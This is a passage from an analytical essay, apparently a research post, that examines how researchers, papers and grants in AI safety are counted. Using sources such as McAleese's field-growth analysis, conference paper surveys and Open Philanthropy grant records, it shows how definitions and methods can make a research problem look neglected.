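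If Arb Research had used the Singapore priorities as its rows, the emptiest ones would probably have included incident response and labelling AI-generated images. Both fall largely outside the review's scope, so their rows would be nearly empty no matter how many people worked on them. When the same agendas are matched to davidad's problems, the row for pivotal processes is nearly empty. Anyone who claims to have found a gap this way should therefore name the list of problems they used and check the survey's scope.

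By that standard, philosophical competence is the most plausible gap among Dai's five problems. The review could have included it but has no agenda for it. However, it is on only one of the three problem lists, so the case that it matters depends largely on Dai's argument. A problem can also have few researchers for good reason.

The Singapore Consensus calls the assessment of AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized" in current research. This claim of neglect has the opposite weakness, in that it has broad backing from the contributors but no count of the people working on the problem. The shallow review can't provide a count because much of this work is outside its scope.

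## Counting researchers

A headcount could show whether few people work on a problem if its categories match that problem. The main public headcount of the field is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) by Stephen McAleese, who sorts people by employer. In 2022 he estimated that there were about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. For 2025 he counts 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and about 500 non-technical FTEs, or roughly 1,100 in total.

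McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, and Ryan Kidd of MATS, a fellowship for new safety researchers, gave him further data. He estimated each organisation's staff from its team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and the people associated with them, and he calls the result "an intuitive guess". He then assigned each organisation to one category, added up the numbers for every year since 2010 and fitted curves to the totals. In the curves for technical work, the number of organisations grows by 24% a year and the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) by 21%.

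The table has some small errors. A commenter noticed that it listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese called this a mistake, and the table now lists Apart once, with 30. The current table has 66 active organisations, one fewer than the post claims, although their FTEs do add up to 604.

### What "miscellaneous" contains

Adding up the rows for active organisations gives these totals:

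| Category | Organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 15 | 190 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 |
| Evals | 3 | 100 |
| LLM safety (work on language models) | 14 | 82 |
| Thirteen smaller categories | 24 | 110 |

McAleese names miscellaneous research, LLM safety and interpretability as the three largest categories by both organisations and FTEs. But evals has more FTEs than LLM safety, because the UK's AI Security Institute alone has 50.

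The miscellaneous research category contains 190 people, nearly a third of the field. McAleese says their work is mostly experimental, on subjects such as jailbreaks, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to check). None of these subjects has its own category, so a funder can't tell whether ten people work on scalable oversight or a hundred.

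Some of the 190 may not be doing research. MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety account for 48 of them. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists MATS as a fellowship and the other two as coworking and event spaces.

The named categories can mislead as well. McAleese counts 1 FTE under "Provably safe AI", at ARIA, a British government research funder. The 2025 shallow review has an agenda on nearly the same subject, Guaranteed-Safe AI, which also lists Max Tegmark and the research organisation LawZero. McAleese puts Tegmark's group (5 FTEs) under interpretability and LawZero (10 FTEs) under miscellaneous. Someone looking for gaps would see one person working on provable safety, while the shallow review estimates between 10 and 100.

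Large companies cause the same problem on a bigger scale. All 30 of Google DeepMind's FTEs are listed under miscellaneous, although McAleese cites its interpretability team as an example of the people he means to count. All 40 of Anthropic's are listed under interpretability and make up a third of that category's total. Splitting each company's staff between several categories would help, but it would take more information than a team page usually provides.

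### How fast the field is growing

To draw the growth curve, McAleese assumed that every organisation had always had its present number of staff. He therefore counted 30 safety FTEs at DeepMind in every year since its founding in 2010. The table's rows for 2015 add up to 56 FTEs, more than half of them at DeepMind. A commenter who was around at the time guessed that at most 30 people had been doing this kind of work, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high.

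Inflating the early years makes growth look slower than it was. Missing organisations could make it look faster. The table includes only three organisations that have closed, all in 2024, so any that closed earlier and went unnoticed would be missing from the counts for the years when they were active.

The choice of starting figure affects the growth rate even more. McAleese estimated 300 technical FTEs in 2022, and growth from there to 604 in 2025 would be 26% a year. But the new table includes organisations he had left out in 2022, and its rows for that year add up to 386, which makes growth 16% a year. For non-technical work, growth is about 70% a year from the old estimate of 100 and about 18% from the new table's 294.

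McAleese reports growth of about 30% for non-technical work, based on a linear trend. Such a trend adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth keeps falling and no single rate describes it.

A rising headcount also doesn't mean safety's share of AI work is rising. One commenter on the post estimated that AI capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, and 80,000 Hours likewise thinks the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in staff and funding.

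### How many people the count misses

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept going up. His 2022 estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 was below 50, and his 2025 estimate for the same year was above 100. The commenter suggested that McAleese was discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If he was still missing people at the same rate, the true current number would be 50–100% higher than his count, or about 906 to 1,208.

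McAleese replied that he had included more organisations this time, which fits the commenter's explanation. He also pointed out that his old model assumed each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the new one uses its current staff count for every year. That change raises the 2016 figures but not the 2025 ones, so the 2016 revision overstates how many people he is likely to be missing now.

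The revision for 2022 is a better guide, because organisations had less time to grow between 2022 and 2025. It raised the count by 29%, from 300 to 386, and the same correction to the 2025 count would give about 780. Some of the 29% increase still comes from the change of model. On the other hand, a revision can only include people McAleese has since found, and his method will keep missing some.

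A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese was counting only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that much of the work happens elsewhere, especially in universities. He also thought that many Chinese groups were missing, and estimated that his centre had 18 technical FTEs, while the table lists 10. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field.

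The count also contains overestimates. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, which would reduce its entry from 25 FTEs to about 6. McAleese gives no range for his total, whereas an older 80,000 Hours estimate of about 400 people had a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

### Staff at the AI companies

Commenters also questioned the company figures. One thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by the low numbers for DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese said he had estimated the figures from the companies' research agendas and outputs, counting teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He acknowledged this could miss many employees who work on safety some of the time.

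The companies have not published figures that would settle the matter. Olson (2026) sought an outside estimate for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March. According to Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the companies declined to provide staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

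McAleese's technical table has 85 FTEs at the same four companies, none of them at xAI. Glass.ai's total is more than four times as high, apparently mainly because its definition is wider. Glass.ai included security staff, people who try to prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health, temporary fellows, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Some of these people would fall outside most definitions of AI safety research.

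OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work. If so, an outsider can't count safety staff from job titles, and the company would have to decide how much of each person's work to include. A breakdown by research problem would be more useful to someone looking for gaps, but Glass.ai's total doesn't provide one.

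### Other estimates from 2026

80,000 Hours now thinks the field is considerably larger than McAleese's total. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, calls 1,100 a likely undercount because it covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. She estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from AGI, but doesn't explain how she arrived at this. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in an undated comment that the organisation had commissioned newer, unpublished estimates from a superforecaster. He was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands" for misalignment alone.

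The fieldbuilding guide gives a lower figure of over a thousand people in 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017. A footnote cites McAleese for the recent figures and Todd for 2017, so the guide does not independently support McAleese's count. Combining the two sources also exaggerates the growth, which the guide puts at 3,000%. McAleese's own tables have about 220 people in 2017, which implies a fivefold increase. His 2017 figure is inflated for the reasons above, so the real increase is probably between these two estimates.

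The same guide contains better evidence of an undercount. It reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has nearly 1,000 former students in full-time AI safety roles. If the whole field had only 1,100 people, around nine in ten of them would have to be BlueDot alumni. BlueDot may define safety roles broadly, and the field has grown since 2025, but it seems more likely that McAleese's count leaves out many people.

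Research fellows add to the uncertainty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships this year. If 2,000 of them each worked full time for three months, they would contribute 500 FTEs, almost as many as McAleese's entire technical count. His table doesn't list fellows separately, and its 20 FTEs for MATS are far too few to include them all.

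Many fellows may leave the field after their fellowships. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautions that less prestigious, shorter or remote programmes may do worse. At 21% annual growth, McAleese's 604 FTEs would increase by about 127 in a year. If a tenth of the 2,000 fellows found permanent research jobs, they would add 200 researchers, so the field would grow faster than 21% unless many others left.

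### More than 500 people on one agenda

McAleese's total of 604 seems hard to reconcile with Arb Research's estimate of more than 500 FTEs working "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone. Only 90 of the 604 are at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, which do much of the work on iterative alignment.

The two estimates are compatible because they count different people. Most AI companies have post-training teams, which adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. Arb Research would count an engineer on such a team who makes a model follow instructions more reliably, since its definition of AI safety includes following instructions. McAleese would probably leave her out because her team's main job is to improve a product.

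Suppose the only people in both counts are the 90 at the four companies. Adding the other 514 from McAleese's table to Arb Research's 500 would give a field of just over 1,000 people, about half of them on iterative alignment. McAleese's 11 FTEs in AI control would then make up 1.1% of the field instead of 1.8%. A claim that only 1% of researchers work on a problem therefore depends heavily on whether the total includes post-training teams.

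### Ranking the small agendas

The shallow review's website sorts people by agenda, which should suit someone looking for neglected problems better than McAleese's list of organisations. It has staff estimates for 63 of its 74 agendas. It gives no figure for iterative alignment or agent foundations, though McAleese counts 8 FTEs working on agent foundations at three organisations.

Most of the estimates are wide ranges. Control is estimated to have 5 to 50 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, is estimated to have 10 to 100. Eleven agendas are listed at 10 to 50 and ten at 1 to 10. Those ten include natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts), tests for hidden messages in models' outputs, and research on how stories about AI influence the models trained on them.

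When two agendas' ranges don't overlap, we can be fairly confident which has more people. Reverse engineering, with 100 to 200 FTEs, almost certainly has more than the tests for hidden messages. But nobody can tell from these figures which of the ten smallest agendas has the fewest people, or whether any of them is smaller than the learning-theoretic agenda, estimated at 3 FTEs. The difference matters to a funder because one more researcher would double an agenda with 1 FTE but add only a tenth to one with 10.

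Adding the estimates together introduces more error. The estimates for the 14 white-box agendas total between 384 and 934 FTEs, while McAleese estimates 122 for interpretability. Part of the gap arises because he assigns each organisation to only one category, but the review also counts some people more than once. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "Other interpretability" are each estimated at 30 to 60 FTEs, and the website lists the same names for both.

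For the smallest agendas, a funder could get a better estimate by asking the researchers the review names. Tiling agents, one of the ten, studies whether an aligned AI would stay aligned as it modified itself. The website names only Abram Demski under this agenda, and it also lists him under agent foundations. If nobody else works on tiling agents and he splits his time between the two, the true figure is less than 1 FTE, which is below the published range.

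## Counting papers

Each paper's title and abstract describe its subject, so a paper count can divide one organisation's work between several problems. McAleese's headcount couldn't do this, because it put each organisation in a single category. To count papers, researchers choose where to look, select the papers on AI safety, remove duplicates, assign topics, and add up the papers or their citations. A mistake or a narrow choice at any step can make a widely studied problem look neglected.

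### Where to look

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for research on two ways AI assistants could harm their users: deskilling, when people lose a skill because they leave it to AI, and addiction. They searched the proceedings of three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and of the conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics. In 2025 these conferences published about 18,000 papers, 10 of them on cognitive and mental health. Among papers from the four years starting in 2022, they found two on addiction and none on deskilling.

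Yet Chalkidis and Søgaard also describe much research on deskilling from other fields. One study, published in a medical journal, found that doctors became substantially worse at colonoscopies after regularly using an AI assistant. Another, published at a conference on human–computer interaction, surveyed more than 300 knowledge workers about AI and critical thinking. The count therefore supports the claim that machine-learning conferences overlook deskilling, but a funder who wants to know whether anyone studies it would have to search medicine, education and psychology too.

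The choice of venues can also change which side of a subject looks neglected. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security into 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Attack papers outnumber defence papers by 2.10 to 1 among those from security conferences, but by 1.12 to 1 among those from AI conferences. The NeurIPS papers include more on defence than on attack.

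Counts of peer-reviewed conference papers also leave out much of what safety researchers write. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Only two were mainly about AI control. The 2025 shallow review lists 22 outputs on control from one year, but it includes preprints and blog posts, which Silva left out along with workshops, journals and industry reports. Some of those preprints may reach a conference later. Silva also gave each paper one main topic, so a paper that tested a control method by attacking a model may be under red-teaming.

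### Keywords

A keyword search is easy to run and repeat, but a single word can multiply the result. A history of the field posted on LessWrong in 2026 gives counts of arXiv papers for 23 research directions. The first search for interpretability papers included the word "interpretability" by itself, which researchers throughout machine learning use, often with no connection to safety. When the author dropped that word and kept narrower terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders", the count fell severalfold. The narrower count still rose from 69 papers in 2021 to 657 in 2025, so the broad keyword inflated the total but does not account for the growth.

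Other terms match too few papers. The same author found hardly any arXiv papers on agent foundations before 2024, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had turned to that kind of work in 2013. The phrase was newer than the subject, so a plot of the results would make the field appear to start in 2024.

Chalkidis and Søgaard list "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation" as their keywords for deskilling. They discuss a preprint by Shen and Tamkin that tested whether novice software engineers learn less with AI assistance. Its title, "How AI Impacts Skill Formation", contains none of these keywords, so the search would find such a paper only if its abstract used one. Chalkidis and Søgaard adjusted their keywords after inspecting some results, but there were too many papers to check the matches by hand, and they offer the numbers as general trends. A count of zero can be wrong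 only if the search missed relevant papers.

Search terms can also decide which problem looks biggest. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with building, running or retiring a system. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added 117. They read these papers, kept 383 and sorted those into eight types of risk.

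The largest type was "noise and outliers", which covers models that fail on corrupted or unusual data. Researchers call resistance to such data "robustness", so the search was well suited to finding this work. The search had no term for interpretability or human oversight, so papers on those subjects got in only if they used one of the three safety words or had been cited in the right place. The smallest type, "undesirable behaviour", includes papers on AI systems that modify themselves or resist correction, and papers that directly discuss existential risk.

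Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research deals with far more than existential risk, and the 383 papers are good evidence for this. The papers are much weaker evidence that few people work on existential risk, because the search left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of that risk takes place. The authors acknowledge the omission.

### Classifiers

A language model can use an abstract to determine whether "alignment" refers to human values or to lining up two images, but somebody still has to define AI safety. Silva used a model to sort papers into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. He defined safety as work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and put discrimination and loss of privacy under ethics.

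The model first screened every paper, keeping doubtful cases, and marked 3,172 as safety papers. A second round removed papers in which safety was only a side note, leaving 2,182. Silva had a different model repeat both rounds on samples. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first round, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note. Because most papers passed that second test, the models would often have agreed on it by chance.

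Changing the definition had a much larger effect. Roytburg and Miller had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences, using keywords and then a language model. Silva matched the two datasets and found 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Only 27.3% of them were safety papers under the new definition, while 31.0% became reliability papers and 32.1% became general machine learning papers. The two studies agreed on 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics.

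The disagreement is mostly about robustness, uncertainty and explanation, which Roytburg and Miller included. If a topic had 50 papers that counted under both definitions, it would make up about 2.7% of the field by their broader definition and 9.7% by the narrower one.

### Duplicates

One piece of research can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a company blog post. Zhang removed duplicates by comparing titles after converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation and extra spaces. This works for copies with the same title, but authors often change the title between versions. For example, an earlier version of OpenAI's paper "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" is titled "Aligning language models to follow instructions", so comparing titles would count them as two works.

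Adding up topics also counts some papers more than once. In the LessWrong data, a paper can match several of the 23 searches, and some topics are part of others. The author therefore ran one combined search that counted each paper once. It found 351 safety papers in 2021, 890 in 2023 and 3,813 in 2025. The author trusts this series more than the sum of the topics, though it still depends on the search phrases and misses any paper that uses none of them.

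*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) may count some papers twice. It compares research from five AI companies and six American universities, and reports 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439 on generative AI. But its table lists 8,261 papers under "all generative AI", and 8,261 plus 1,178 is exactly 9,439. Either the "all generative AI" row leaves out the safety papers, despite its name, or the total includes them twice. Safety's share is 12.5% in the first case and 14.3% in the second.

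### Papers, shares and citations

The number of papers on a topic can rise while its share falls. Silva reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and says the topic has almost disappeared. But the total number of safety papers at these conferences grew from 34 to 1,282, so the number on agent foundations rose from 6 to about 8.

A rising number of papers doesn't show that effort rose equally fast, either. Between 2023 and 2025, Silva's count of safety papers grew eightfold and the combined LessWrong count more than fourfold. At McAleese's 21% growth rate, the number of technical safety staff would have risen by less than half over two years. The ten conferences almost doubled in size, which explains part of the increase there. The rest may include papers by many authors outside safety organisations, whom McAleese didn't count, and by researchers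 who have started to describe existing work as safety.

Citation counts can rank institutions differently from paper counts. Strauss and colleagues divided each paper between its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, New York University had 411 papers on generative AI and OpenAI had 64, but OpenAI's papers had about two and a half times as many citations.

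Citation counts help show whose work other researchers read. They are a poor guide to neglect, because one famous paper can give a nearly abandoned topic a high total, and new work has had no time to collect citations. Totals also depend heavily on a few papers. The data omitted the OpenAI paper on following instructions, whose 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total by 73%.

### Four studies and the gaps they found

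| Study | Corpus | What counts as safety | Method | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | Technical and policy work that reduces harm or makes models more reliable, before or after release | A language model sorts papers; keywords find high-risk uses and harms | Risks from deployed systems, the subject of 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers |
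| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023 | Papers that state a need for safe AI and apply beyond one use | Database search, then reading and coding by hand | "Undesirable behaviour" is the smallest of eight risk types |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Papers from leading AI conferences, 2022 to 2025 | A broad set of harms, including toxic language, unfairness, false information and misuse | Keywords in titles and abstracts | Deskilling and addiction |
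| Silva | 69,290 papers from ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Work on highly capable systems and severe risks, with discrimination under ethics | Language models in two rounds | Race and harm to Black communities |

The last two studies cover many of the same conferences but seem to contradict each other, mainly because Chalkidis and Søgaard count research on fairness as safety and Silva counts it as ethics. Chalkidis and Søgaard find that discrimination and hate speech are among the most studied areas of AI safety. Silva finds that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race, and that none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

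Their totals fit this explanation. In 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard classed about 12% of papers as safety. Silva classed 6.4% as safety and 6.0% as ethics, or 12.4% together. The match may be partly luck, since the conferences and methods differ, but the two studies probably counted much the same research and differed in how much of it they called safety.

Silva saw that the definition would produce part of the result and added three measures to avoid this. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on how the model sorted the papers, because it had already put most work on bias under ethics. The other two are more convincing. Of 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, only 3 describe the racial harm in safety terms. And 55% of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers.

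Some of this research is about safety measures. Several papers found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English, and presented this as a matter of ethics. A safety researcher who designs such filters could miss those papers by searching only for "AI safety". In this case, people have done some of the work, and the gap is between two research communities. Across both fields, however, only 77 papers name Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva calls this a minimum because the model read only abstracts and missed some, such as those that referred to "dark-skinned patients".

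None of the studies could have found all four gaps. Silva sorted papers into 39 narrower topics, but none is for deskilling or addiction. Chalkidis and Søgaard have no category for loss of control. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers tied to one application, so they would probably have left out a study of a chatbot in hospitals, which Strauss and colleagues would count under medical risks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh were mapping the whole field, but the other researchers had a particular gap in mind and built categories that could measure it. That is a reasonable way to test whether a topic is neglected, but it can't show that the topic is more neglected than others nobody measured.

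A study of a single gap makes a near-zero paper count look more unusual than it is. Chalkidis and Søgaard compare cognitive and mental health with four large areas of research, and it comes last. Silva's data include other topics with few papers in six years, with 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities and 1 on biological risk. A funder who learned only about deskilling might think no other topic was so overlooked at these conferences.

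The finding on addiction has some independent support. Strauss and colleagues started from institutions instead of conferences. After dividing papers between institutions, they found 6 from companies and 16 from universities on sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users), persuasion and related behaviour. None dealt with addiction or users forming relationships with AI. Both studies searched for words such as "addictive", so they could have missed the same papers, but two searches that started in different places and found almost nothing are still better evidence than one.

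Chalkidis and Søgaard also suggest reasons for the gap, though they say these rest largely on their own perception. An offensive answer is visible in the text, so researchers can collect examples and build a test. People lose a skill gradually over many conversations, and no single answer shows the loss. Deskilling resembles Wei Dai's illegible problems, except that newspapers have covered it widely and most readers would understand it.

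The 4% that Strauss and colleagues report for companies is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, of which only about 16% are on safety and reliability. The keyword searches can also miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. The medical search uses terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper that mentions only patients. The finance search includes any paper with "finance" or "financial" in its abstract, and only 18% of its results are safety papers. The category may therefore include tools for predicting share prices and leave out some research on medical harm.

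### When a safety method becomes standard practice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. It grew partly out of safety research and is now a standard way to prepare commercial language models for release. In the LessWrong data, the number of papers on RLHF and related methods rises from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Taken at face value, this increase would make human feedback one of the most successful cases of attracting people to a safety problem.

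Many of those authors were probably trying to build a more useful product or a cheaper training method. Silva found only 398 safety papers on alignment training in six years of conference proceedings. This count is lower partly because many preprints never reach these conferences, and partly because Silva required safety to be a main purpose of the paper.

Including and excluding this research both cause problems. If a surveyor includes all of it, the field looks larger and every other topic's share shrinks. In a corpus of 3,813 papers that contained all 1,777 on human feedback, a topic with 40 papers would make up 1.0%, or 2.0% if the surveyor removed the human feedback papers. But removing them would discard work on whether training on human approval teaches models to flatter people, which is a safety question by most definitions. A surveyor could keep the papers that state a safety purpose,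 as Silva did, and report the rest separately.

### Work that companies do not publish

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had earlier studied safety papers from AI companies, but covered only technical research on models before their release. Strauss and colleagues used some of that study's data, extended the scope to deployed systems and broadly confirmed the study's findings about what companies emphasise. They found that companies concentrate on alignment and testing models, while research on ethics and bias comes mainly from universities.

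Company papers are hard to collect even when they are public. OpenAlex, a large open database of research, has no papers from Anthropic, so a study that relied on it would count none from one of the main employers of safety researchers. To fill this gap, Strauss and colleagues collected papers and research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They did not do the same for Meta, which probably makes Meta's output look smaller than it is.

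Publication databases don't include research that companies keep private. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they mention reports that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Google DeepMind wrote 969 of the 1,527 company papers in their adjusted count. If it had withheld a third of those papers, the companies' total would have been about a fifth lower, even with every researcher doing the same work.

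Secrecy also affects some topics more than others. An academic who breaks into an AI system can publish the result, but a company that blocks the attack has little reason to explain how. Zhang cites researchers who knew of no industry defences against several kinds of model theft, and notes that such defences may exist but be unpublished. The shortage of defence papers could therefore partly reflect what companies choose to disclose.

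Research on deployed systems has the same difficulty, probably to a greater degree. Companies have the records of how people use their products and what goes wrong, and those records could expose them to lawsuits. Companies may publish few papers on deployment risks because they rarely study them or because they keep the results private. Strauss and colleagues still see a problem if the results are private, because regulators and outside researchers can't use findings they never see. If nobody has done the research, a funder could pay for new studies, but if the results are private, it might do more good by supporting efforts to give outsiders access to company data.

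Documents that companies publish with their models offer a partial check. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, which describe a model's risks and tests, but Chalkidis and Søgaard searched these and similar documents from seven model families, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and checked the matches by hand. They found little about deskilling or addiction there too. This makes it somewhat less likely that companies had large programmes on either problem before the end of 2025, though a company could have left findings it considered embarrassing out of both its papers and its system cards.

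## Breaking down the funding

Because grant databases include work that hasn't produced any papers yet, they could show that a problem has attracted support before a paper count does. But most grant records give only a recipient, an amount and a sentence about the purpose, so somebody has to decide which research problem each grant belongs to.

### From a grant record to a research problem

Some funding records state the research topic. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) lists $116,072 for a postdoctoral position in mechanistic interpretability, so a surveyor can count the whole amount as funding for that topic.

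General-support grants are harder to classify by research area. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* reports a $2,178,700 grant to an organisation that works on capability evaluations, interpretability and governance, but doesn't break the amount down by area. A surveyor who files the whole grant under evaluations, Apollo's main activity, records nothing for interpretability, while one who splits it equally among the three areas records about $726,000 for it.

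Giving a range avoids guessing how much of a grant went to each cause. An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum did this for the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant-making programme that the investor Jaan Tallinn started funding in 2019. For each cause, the minimum counted only grants to organisations that worked mainly on it, and the maximum counted grants to every organisation that did some work on it. By this method, the Apollo grant would add nothing to the minimum for interpretability and $2.18 million to the maximum. The analysis used the midpoint as its best guess, although the records give no evidence that the true amount lies halfway.

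A surveyor also has to decide which year or years to count each grant in. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI about $11 million over five years. If a table counts the whole award in 2021, it shows nothing for later years, and a reader could think the center lost its funding in 2022. Spreading the award over its term gives about $2.2 million a year. McAleese, in his overview of the field's funding, says such multi-year awards explain why Open Philanthropy's giving seems to vary so much.

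Adding up funding totals from different sources can count the same money twice. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on AI safety, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the two funders' totals counts that $5 million twice. Mixing funders' records with recipients' announcements causes the same error. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI reports its commitments for 2025 from several funders. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that copies grant records, lists one of these, $28,675,000 over three years from Open Philanthropy. Adding both figures would give nearly $59 million instead of just over $30 million.

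Some announced money never arrives. The FTX Future Fund closed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. The LessWrong history of the field cited in the previous section records about $160 million in pledges from the fund but only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants. The fund also supported other causes, so the difference isn't all unpaid AI safety money. McAleese puts its AI safety grants up to August 2022 at about $32 million, but warns that grantees may not have received all of it. He left out later grants because many recipients had to return the money.

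### Four views of the same money

The LessWrong history keeps four kinds of money apart.

| View | Amount | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised grants | $763.6 million | 79 entries for philanthropic, government and corporate funders |
| Annual totals | $304.5 million for Open Philanthropy, $3.64 million for the Long-Term Future Fund | What each funder gave in a year |
| Venture capital | $268.5 million | Investments in five safety start-ups |
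| Pledges, budgets and estimates | No total | Promised money, organisations' yearly budgets and estimates for the whole field |

The author never adds these views together, because the first two overlap, investors expect a return, and some sums in the last already include others.

Despite its name, the first view is only partly itemised. It has 79 entries across all funders, but SFF alone recommended 88 grants in 2025. The $144 million it lists for SFF is the sum of that fund's annual totals from 2020 to 2025. Several government entries are whole programme budgets, such as £100 million for a British taskforce and 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for Canada's AI safety institute.

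Open Philanthropy's funding totals $176.77 million in the first view and about $304.5 million in the second, while McAleese gives about $336 million. The first figure is the sum of the individual awards recorded in the history. The second is the sum of annual totals through 2024, taken from a donations website for the years to 2023 and from the funder's grant database for 2024. McAleese worked directly from the grant database. The average grant in his data is $1.67 million, so his total must cover about 200 grants, far more than the history's 79 entries for all funders combined.

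The first two figures cover different work, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the author left out. For the annual series, the author used a total for technical research when a year had one and the funder's full total otherwise. The itemised figure probably includes $55 million for a policy institute, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Long-Term Future Fund's annual totals add up to less than its $6.41 million in itemised grants, so the two can't both be complete.

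Only the itemised view breaks funding down by research topic, and it includes about half of the Open Philanthropy funding that McAleese found. The missing half probably contains many of the smaller grants, since someone compiling 79 entries by hand is likely to start with the largest. Topics funded mainly through small grants would then look less well funded than they are. Even money assigned to a topic often isn't tied to a research problem. Of the $680 million the author could classify, $326.1 million is under field-building, which includes fellowships, regranting funds and the British taskforce.

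### How much went to interpretability

The LessWrong history finds only about $1.04 million in grants for interpretability, and concludes that attention to it is about 37 times what its funding would predict. But McAleese's overview lists one interpretability grant that is larger than that total, $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy to EleutherAI in November 2023.

Open Philanthropy's own record confirms McAleese's figure. The funder recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose to study interpretability at EleutherAI and hire other researchers. Its *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) lists another grant that alone exceeds the history's total. Open Philanthropy also lists smaller grants in *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* and in its record of support for Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher.

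| Recipient | Amount | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | $2,642,273 | Four years |
| Northeastern University, 2024 | $1,095,017 | Two years |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | $737,000 | Two years |
| Northeastern University, 2023 | $116,072 | Not given |
| Neel Nanda | $70,000 | Not given |
| **Total** | **$4,660,362** | |

These five grants come to about four and a half times the history's total. The list is incomplete, and the third grant also pays for course materials and mentoring. But the total excludes Apollo's general support and all money from other funders, so $4.66 million is probably too low for interpretability as a whole.

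The two datasets conflict because they cover different sets of grants. The history can't include the full EleutherAI grant under interpretability, since the grant is larger than the $1.04 million total listed there. The history may omit the grant or include it only in Open Philanthropy's annual total. Spreading the grant over four years doesn't resolve the conflict, because at about $660,000 a year it would still exceed $1.04 million before the end of the second year.

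The factor of 37 compares a topic's share of arXiv papers with its share of grant money:

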